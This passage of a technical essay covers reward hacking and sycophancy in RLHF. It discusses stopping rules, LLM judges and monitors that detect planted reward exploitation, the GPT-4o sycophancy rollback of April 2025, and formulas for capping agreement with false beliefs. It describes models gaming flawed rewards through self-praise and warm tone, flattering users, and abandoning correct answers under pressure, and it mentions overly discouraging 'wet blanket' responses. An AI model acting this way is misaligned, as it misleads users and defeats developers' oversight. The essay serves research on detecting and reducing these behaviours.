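All of these rules need a measurable decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true quality during training, but the developer needs a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. A reward function can therefore be treated as a direction in the space of these lists. They measure a proxy's error as the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, after removing differences that no policy could affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

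At the start of training, the policy can often move almost straight along the proxy. But an action can't have a probability below zero, so the policy eventually reaches the edge of what is possible and has to slide along it, at some angle φ to the proxy. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the policy is then moving at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, and the true reward falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop when

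(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved × length of the proxy vector) < sin θ

For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees and the policy moves in three stretches, at 0, 40 and then 70 degrees to the proxy. If both reward vectors have length 1, the worst-case change in true reward per unit of distance is cos 30° = 0.87 on the first stretch, cos 70° = 0.34 on the second and cos 100° = −0.17 on the third. Training should stop before the third stretch, because true reward could fall there.

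If the proxy was exactly right all along, stopping early has given up a gain of 0.34 per unit of distance over the third stretch. A looser limit gives up more, because training has to stop sooner. With θ at 60 degrees, it has to stop before the second stretch, and at 90 degrees no training is safe.

Karwowski and colleagues also found that optimizing a proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3 percent of their experiments, which used simulated grids, trees and random environments. In the others, stopping early could not have prevented a decline, though it could still have lost reward. The percentage depends on which proxies they tested, some of which they made nearly identical to the true reward.

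The rule would be very hard to apply to a language model. The occupancy measure would need an entry for every possible continuation of every possible text, and a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons doesn't determine the angle between its reward function and one that reflects what people really want.

### A judge that reads the training log

Instead of calculating a statistic, a developer can have a language model read the policy's responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in runs where they knew roughly when the exploitation began. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each response against a list of written criteria. The researchers added a deliberate flaw to that score:

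reward = judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge gave the bonus of 1 to any response with a particular feature: certain words, a tone of warm wishes, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) or HealthBench (medical conversations). It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset.

The researchers dated the onset to the first step where the bonus made up a substantial part of the average reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The best detector was an agent that had access to the prompts, criteria, responses and total reward, but not the separate bonus. A simpler monitor had access to the prompts and responses, including the policy's reasoning, but no reward. The table gives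 their estimates.

| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The monitor, also a language model, looked at three responses from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any one response, which may be why the monitor missed half of the runs. Also giving it the reward didn't help. The agent could search the log and run its own calculations. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the feature appeared at different steps and narrowed down the onset. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and each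 run cost about five cents to check.

However, the agent had the complete log, which in some runs included hundreds of steps after exploitation began. It could help a developer choose an earlier checkpoint after training, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it could detect exploitation during training. Every run in the detector comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't provide a false-alarm rate.

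A general benchmark might not have given a developer reason to stop training either. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits.

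### One stopping time for several behaviors

The six onsets range from step 68 to step 478, even though the policy started from the same model each time. On HealthBench alone, the tone bias appeared at step 68 and self-praise at step 460. If one judge had both flaws and the timing stayed the same, stopping before step 68 would avoid both but give up nearly 400 steps of training. Stopping just before step 460 would avoid the self-praise, but the policy would have exploited the tone bias for most of the run. Wang and colleagues planted only one bias per run, so their results don't show how several would interact.

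Biases tended to appear sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On HealthBench, this odds ratio was 1.02 for tone and 0.57 for self-praise. Sycophancy could well appear early too, because users are often right and agreeing with them is often part of a good answer. If sycophancy rises from the first steps, as it does in some runs, no useful checkpoint will be free of it.

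A stopping time that works for one run may also be wrong for the next. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking in models learning to write code, and found that its onset varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. They therefore use a simulator based on a few smaller runs to predict a range of likely onsets. The simulator also helped them find ways of ordering the same training tasks that allowed 96.6 percent longer training without hacking. Such predictions could help a developer decide how often to check a run, but only for behavior that a detector can already recognize.

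A developer who cares about length, agreement and variety could track each one directly and stop when any of them crosses its limit. The behavior that worsens fastest would then determine how much reward the run can gain, even if the others were well within their limits. A constraint on that behavior alone would allow training to continue. Both approaches require measuring the behavior, which developers don't always do. For example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without a metric for sycophancy.

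## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, released without a sycophancy metric

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week that month, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the update and why its tests did not detect the problem.

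### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did little to announce it. At the time, OpenAI said the update changed how the model saves memories, improved its skills in science and mathematics, and gave it a more intuitive feel (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

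OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025). Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

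A system prompt is quick to change, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that it affects a model's responses less than changes in training do. The rollback was a form of checkpoint selection, but among released versions rather than checkpoints from a single run. It restored the whole earlier version, so users also lost whatever the update had improved. GPT-4o still showed sycophancy after the rollback. According to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), it had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

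### How the primary reward lost influence

For reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses a weighted combination of rewards. These rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

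OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward had probably added to the shift, because user ratings can favor agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

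An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless alone can cause trouble together. Suppose the existing reward scores a flattering response 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of two changes raises its relative score by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the flattering response 0.2 points behind, but both together put it 0.1 points ahead. If the starting model flatters in 20 percent of its responses and the KL weight β is 0.25, the ideal tuned policy flatters 3 percent of the time with neither change, 10 percent with one and 27 percent with both. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the rise to 27 percent, and a test that doesn't count flattery would also miss the rise to 10 percent.

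A floor on the primary reward, like those Moskovitz and colleagues tested, might have kept the new reward from outweighing it, but only if the more sycophantic answers had lowered the average primary reward to that floor.

### What the release tests measured

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

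The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow its overall progress. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related behaviors, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but this work was not part of the release process.

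Internal experts had also talked with the model. Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, though OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

### Approval as a check on approval

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. If people like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model will score higher on both the reward and the test.

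Suppose an update lowers the average quality of answers by 0.2 points, but users' ratings rise by 0.5 points because of the extra agreement, for a net change in approval of +0.3. Testing on ten times as many users would narrow the margin of error around +0.3 but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to −0.2, the change in quality. Choosing checkpoints by approval would favor the more sycophantic ones, and an automatic rule that stops training when approval drops would let the run continue.

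User ratings still help find problems that users dislike. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped reveal the sycophancy after the full release. OpenAI doesn't explain why this feedback differed so much from the A/B test results. One possibility is that the average improved while a minority of responses became much worse.

The experts' doubts were independent of users' approval, but they were vague. Their weight as evidence depends on how often testers have similar doubts about good updates. If testers doubt 80 percent of bad updates and 40 percent of good ones, their doubts only double the odds that an update is bad. If they doubt the same share of bad updates but only 5 percent of good ones, the odds rise sixteenfold. OpenAI hasn't published these rates. A direct test for sycophancy would have given the company more specific evidence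 to weigh against the A/B results.

### The promised remedies

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Other promised measures were:

- an optional early testing phase for some releases
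- more weight on hands-on testing in launch decisions
- better offline evaluations and A/B tests
- explanations of known limitations with each update

The commitment to block launches addresses the decision that went wrong in April. But OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts how high a sycophancy score would have to be to stop a release, so outsiders can't check whether the company has kept that commitment.

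In its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help when users enjoy flattery at first but tire of it, or later regret a decision that the model encouraged. It would help less with users who never find out that the model endorsed a mistake. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

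### Sycophancy scores in GPT-5's training

In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model directly against sycophancy. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal. The card doesn't describe a threshold or a multiplier, so the score appears to be another term in the combined reward rather than a constraint.

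OpenAI then tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages that might elicit sycophancy, where lower scores are better. It also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, which here tracked the side effect itself instead of approval.

| Model | Offline score | Prevalence in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
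| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

The offline score for gpt-5-main, the model that answers most questions, was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's. This drop is close to the preliminary reductions in real use, which is some evidence that the offline test predicts how the model behaves with users.

OpenAI gives only relative changes in prevalence, so a 69 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of responses to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, so the figures don't show how sycophantic the April update had been. The card also doesn't establish whether training and evaluation used different scoring methods. If they used the same one, the evaluations would miss any sycophancy that the method missed in training.

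### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards cover sycophancy much less. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't report a sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but these cards don't show whether such measurements influenced its launch decisions.

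The cards do report on emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had introduced a set of test conversations in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. In the 2026 version of the test, a simulated user talks with the model at length, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. The test covers some of the harm that the April update could cause, such as unhealthy dependence on the model, but a model could do well on it and still endorse a user's faulty business plan.

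OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of the model's messages violated policy, a statistically significant increase from 3.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI went ahead because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

This was better evidence than the A/B test of April 2025, because OpenAI looked for harmful responses directly. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so their error rates don't reflect ordinary use. But online experiments can easily miss a change in how often a rare kind of response occurs. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful under the old model, and the new model raises the rate by half. With 100,000 responses from each, the expected counts are 10 and 15, a difference of only about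 one standard error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of the model. Its alignment section focuses on whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or takes unauthorized actions, and doesn't give a separate sycophancy score.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, became slightly more common. A developer who measures only agreement could mistake such responses for progress, so it makes sense to track both sycophancy and "wet blanket" responses. Another Anthropic system card has a separate section on sycophancy in response to user-provided prompts.

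Independent tests also suggest that a single sycophancy score isn't enough. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had largely disappeared, but the tendency to tailor praise to a user's preference was stronger than in the original study. A release test built around the first behavior would show steady improvement and miss the second. Tests with a fixed set of messages also can't show how a model responds when a user keeps pushing, which the sycophancy benchmark *SPINE* (2026) measures.

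### The missing ablation

OpenAI has not published an ablation of the April update, which would involve retraining the model with one of the changes left out. If there were three changes, testing every combination would take eight training runs. A simpler comparison would take five: one with all three changes, one with none, and three that each leave out one change. If leaving out the thumbs-up reward removed most of the added sycophancy while leaving out the others did little, that reward would be the main cause. If leaving out any one of the three removed most of it, the cause would be the combination, as OpenAI's early assessment suggests.

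The company also hasn't published a training curve showing how sycophancy changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, which would help show whether an earlier checkpoint could have avoided the problem while keeping most of the useful gains. The public evidence fits a badly weighted reward just as well as it fits too much optimization, which is how the incident is often described.

The later improvement has the same gap, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides the sycophancy reward, and OpenAI hasn't reported results for a version of GPT-5 trained without that reward. Researchers can study the effect of training on sycophancy more closely in open models when developers release checkpoints from successive stages, as in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). But they can't reproduce the training run behind the April update without knowing GPT-4o's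 rewards and their weights.

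## Capping sycophancy at the level of the base model

Developers can check whether a reward is likely to make a model more sycophantic before they train the model on it. They can sample responses from the model, score them with the reward, and see whether the responses that endorse a user's false belief tend to score highest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia give an exact formula for the resulting change in sycophancy. They also derive a constraint that keeps a model from agreeing with false claims more often than it did before RLHF, and the smallest correction to the reward that enforces it.

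The base policy in the theory is the model at the start of RLHF, usually an SFT model. Other researchers use "base model" for the raw text predictor that comes before SFT. The level of a cap may depend on which model is meant, because models can become more sycophantic between those two points.

### The drift formula

Let g be any measurable behavior of a response. For sycophancy, g is the agreement indicator A, which is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues write the RLHF objective as

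maximize E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Their β is the reciprocal of the usual KL weight, so a larger β means stronger optimization, and the ideal policy reweights each response by e^(βr). If E₀ is an average under the base policy and Z is E₀[e^(βr)], the new average of g is E₀[g · e^(βr)]/Z. Subtracting the old average gives

E[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g · e^(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

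Since Z is positive, the behavior becomes more common exactly when it covaries, under the base policy, with the exponentiated reward. For a yes-or-no behavior such as agreement, the formula becomes

change = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of agreeing and correcting responses under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) within each group.

Suppose 30 percent of the base policy's responses agree with a false claim. Responses that agree with the claim get a reward of 1.0, and those that correct it get 0.5. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1.65 and Z is 1.97. Agreement therefore rises by 0.21 × 1.07/1.97, or 11 percentage points, to 41 percent. At β = 2, it rises to 54 percent.

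The product p₁ · p₀ is largest when the base policy is evenly split between the two responses. If only 2 percent of its responses had agreed with the user, the same rewards at β = 2 would have raised agreement to just 5 percent. Optimization therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability, whatever the user believes.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. If U is the share of base responses that score no higher than a given response, then

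change = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

In the extreme case where every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, the selected response corrects the user only if all n samples do. If each sample has a 30 percent chance of agreeing, choosing the best of four would raise agreement to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The best-of-n formula describes the sampling exactly, but the RLHF formula assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

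### Drift from the first step

When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the drift formula reduces to

change ≈ β · Cov₀(g, r)

For agreement, the covariance is p₁ · p₀ times the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the tilt is positive, agreement starts to rise as soon as optimization begins. In the example, the covariance is 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105, so even β = 0.1 raises agreement by about one percentage point.

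Early stopping doesn't reduce how much agreement rises per unit of reward gained. Setting g = r in the same formula shows that the average reward initially rises by β times its variance. Each unit of reward therefore raises agreement by Cov₀(A, r)/Var₀(r), no matter when training stops. If responses also differed in other ways, so that the reward had a variance of 1, gaining 0.1 in average reward would raise agreement by about one percentage point.

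The 40 runs in *From Preference Data to Personalization* are consistent with this. Models trained to emphasize a value were more likely to endorse claims they should have challenged than models trained to suppress it. The gap was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values that made the judge favor sycophantic responses. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, as one would expect if some rubrics favored sycophancy and others disfavored it.

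Stronger optimization can reverse the drift, because e^(βr) gives increasing weight to the highest rewards as β grows. Suppose correcting responses always score 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, so the tilt favors correction at first. Starting from 30 percent, agreement falls to 26 percent at β = 0.5, then rises to 31 percent at β = 1 and 71 percent at β = 2. A developer who tested for sycophancy only early in training would conclude that training was reducing it. Early stopping would work well here if the developer kept measuring sycophancy during the run.

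### How preference data creates a tilt

Annotators create a tilt only when they choose between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two correcting ones, gives no information about the difference between the groups. Shapira and colleagues prove that if annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in these mixed pairs.

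Because this is an average of log-odds, annotators can choose agreement most of the time without creating a positive tilt. For example, suppose they prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and only 1 percent of the time in the rest, where the agreeing response is absurd. They choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 in the ordinary pairs and −4.6 in the absurd ones, which average to −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

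Annotators could favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* provides some evidence through an audit of human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions; HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labeled by crowdworkers who imagined themselves as the user; and Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margins were 23.4, 3.4 and −2.3 points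 in the same order of datasets. This ranking matches the conjecture's prediction, but the datasets also differ in their questions, responses and instructions.

The audit also found that the preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. On valid factual claims, the margins were 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.5 in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Much of what a reward model learns about agreement could therefore be worth keeping, and a correction should affect only prompts where the user is wrong.

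### The cap and the penalty it implies

The no-amplification cap requires that the tuned policy agree with a false belief in a prompt no more often than the base policy does. Many policies satisfy this, including the base policy. Shapira and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It also has the highest RLHF objective value of any policy that satisfies the cap.

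That policy takes the ordinary RLHF solution, multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by one common factor and rescales. If the factor is e^(−βλ), the result is what RLHF would produce with the corrected reward

r − λA

The penalty λ is a Lagrange multiplier, but here it has an exact solution. Without a penalty, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ). To return the odds to their starting value, the two factors must cancel:

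(m₁/m₀) · e^(−βλ) = 1, which gives λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

The maximum with zero covers prompts on which RLHF would not have raised agreement. They need no penalty, and any decrease in agreement stands.

In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, λ* is 0.5 at every β, and this penalty returns agreement to 30 percent. It lowers the RLHF objective by only 0.03 points at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 2. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities that RLHF produces within each group, so if the reward model scores a clear correction above a muddled one, training still makes the clear one more likely. Early stopping would have to keep β below about 0.1 to hold agreement at 31 percent, and would lose most of these other improvements.

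The right penalty usually depends on the strength of optimization. In the example where a tenth of agreeing responses score 3, λ* is zero at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 2. A developer who kept the penalty from β = 1 while training at β = 2 would get 68 percent agreement, only slightly less than the 71 percent without any penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty can instead cap average agreement across all prompts with false beliefs, but this allows agreement to increase on some of them. For example, suppose two equally common prompts each start at 30 percent agreement, and the tilt is 1.0 on the first and zero on the second. At β = 1, a penalty of about 0.55 keeps the average at 30 percent, but agreement rises to 40 percent on the first prompt and falls to 20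 percent on the second.

To apply the penalty, a developer must also know which beliefs are false. Suppose the developer applied a penalty of 0.5 to every prompt at β = 2, and the reward had no tilt on prompts where the user was correct. A model that had agreed with correct users 80 percent of the time would then agree with them only 60 percent of the time. It would be less sycophantic by a crude count of agreement, but it would contradict more people who were right.

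### Tilt in public reward models

To see how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers, many from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They added user pressure by either suggesting a wrong answer or questioning the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate and to correct mistakes. Public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

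The two sets of instructions could also have changed the tone of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured tilt may be a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

They next tested whether the tilt predicts the direction of drift. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, sampled responses from an SFT version of Llama 3, and selected the best of n with the same reward model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the tilt had been measured on responses from a different model.

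A version of the Llama model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This fits the theory less directly, because the model came from an open-source project and the comparison doesn't establish that its training reward had a positive tilt. Most prompts in the first test had a negative tilt, but whether average sycophancy rises also depends on how large the tilts are and how undecided the model is on each prompt.

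Shapira and colleagues proved that the correction is minimal for an ideal policy with a perfect agreement detector, but they did not train a model with their cap. It is still unknown whether the cap preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty would.

### Penalizing a probe's agreement score

An earlier experiment comes closest to a test of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They trained it on responses labeled as sycophantic or not, using the activations of the reward model as it read each response. The probe's output is a score S, positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others, which they subtracted from the reward:

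corrected reward = R − λS

They chose λ so that the penalty would vary about three quarters as much as the reward among 32 responses about the same poem. For instance, if the standard deviation was 2 for the rewards and 3 for the probe's scores, λ would be 0.5. The original reward therefore had more influence than the penalty on which response scored highest.

In the test, OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, commented on each of 300 poems three times: once without knowing the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers took the percentage of poems that got more positive feedback when the user liked them than when the user gave no opinion, and subtracted the percentage that got more positive feedback when the user disliked them than when the user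 gave no opinion. The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and would be 100 points for one that follows it completely.

The gap widened as n rose toward 32 with the original reward but narrowed with the corrected one. GPT-4's judgments were separate from the probe, so the narrowing is more than a drop in the penalized score. Each poem's neutral feedback serves as the baseline, so the design also doesn't require deciding whether a poem is good.

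Papadatos and Freedman applied a fixed penalty rather than capping sycophancy at its starting level, and sycophancy fell as optimization increased. They left the trade-off between control and performance to future work, so it's unclear how useful the feedback remained. Choosing the best of 32 responses also produces only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would have far more opportunity to find responses that the probe misjudges.

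The probe's score has no lower limit, so a response that scores −10 gets a higher reward than one that scores −5, even if neither flatters the user. The agreement indicator in the theory stops at zero, so it doesn't reward disagreement beyond an honest correction. With a continuous score, strong optimization could favor needless criticism.

### Influence and firmness

Many sycophancy tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues) explains why this count is hard to interpret. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They read the probabilities that each model gave to the answer letters and calculated

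gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The gap measures how strongly the model prefers its initial answer, and the push measures how much the suggestion influences the model. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model starts with a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5. Another starts with a gap of 5, and the same suggestion pushes it by 3. The first model switches and the second doesn't, although the suggestion had twice as much influence on the second.

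Post-training (SFT and everything after it) widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20. Accuracy changed by a few points on three of the four datasets and rose by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. When users suggested an answer alongside the question, the post-trained models with wider gaps switched less often than their base models, even though the suggestions shifted their preferences at least as much. The wider gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

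Any cap on the rate of agreement can miss an increase in the user's influence. If training doubles the influence of a user's claim but triples the model's firmness, agreement can fall and the cap has no effect, even though the model will give more weight to the user whenever it is unsure. Measuring that influence at equal levels of firmness, as Yao and colleagues did, would reveal the change.

Part of the push toward a suggested answer has nothing to do with the user's opinion. Just mentioning a letter, as in "One of the listed options is B", raised its probability by 50% to 100% as much as a professor's endorsement did. A test that doesn't subtract this effect overestimates how much the model defers to people.

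### What a base-level cap leaves in place

What a cap can accomplish also depends on where sycophancy comes from. Yao and colleagues found that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor over a stranger who was usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons on four datasets in each of five model families, and the released model kept the base model's order in 196 of the 200 cases.

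Post-training sometimes strengthened this deference. In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, a professor's or user's opinion pushed the base model about one logit (one unit of log-odds) further than a bare mention did, and it pushed the released model two to four logits further. The models based on Llama 3.1 changed little. A cap at the level of the raw base model would prevent this increase if it limited the push, but it would preserve the original deference.

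The tendency to give way when a user objects mostly appeared after the base model stage. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models gave up no more than 20 percent of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, though Qwen2.5's base model gave up more of its least firm ones. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest fifth. The comparison excludes OLMo-2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

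Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. Post-trained models followed the sentence "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2's post-trained checkpoints gave up all of their firmest answers.

A cap at the level of the raw base model would therefore prevent most of the capitulation to a bare objection. In the theory, however, the cap is set at the level of the model at the start of RLHF, and SFT may already have caused the problem by then. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most and preference training then reduced the rate, so the cap would have changed nothing. In OLMo-2, capitulation increased at every stage, so a cap at the SFT level would have blocked only the later increases.

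Even the raw base model isn't always a good standard. Llama 3.1's base model switched to an alternative named in the user's reply about half the time, however firmly it had held its answer. A developer can set a lower ceiling instead, and the same derivation gives the penalty. If the ceiling is c, then

λ = (1/β) · log[(p₁/p₀) · (m₁/m₀) / (c/(1 − c))]

or zero if this is negative. In the example with 30 percent initial agreement, a ceiling of 10 percent at β = 2 requires a penalty of about 1.2 instead of 0.5.

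These measurements cover a narrow situation. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, in conversations of only two turns. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but in tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion, suggestions influenced the larger models no less than the smaller ones.

Capping one form of sycophancy doesn't guarantee control of another. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used a probe to find the roughly 3 percent of neurons most predictive of sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and fine-tuned only those. Given two answers, the model's preference for the sycophantic one fell from 91 to 50 percent on questions about language research and from 90 to 50 percent on philosophy, but rose from 50 to 80 percent on political questions.

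### Optimizing against an imperfect detector

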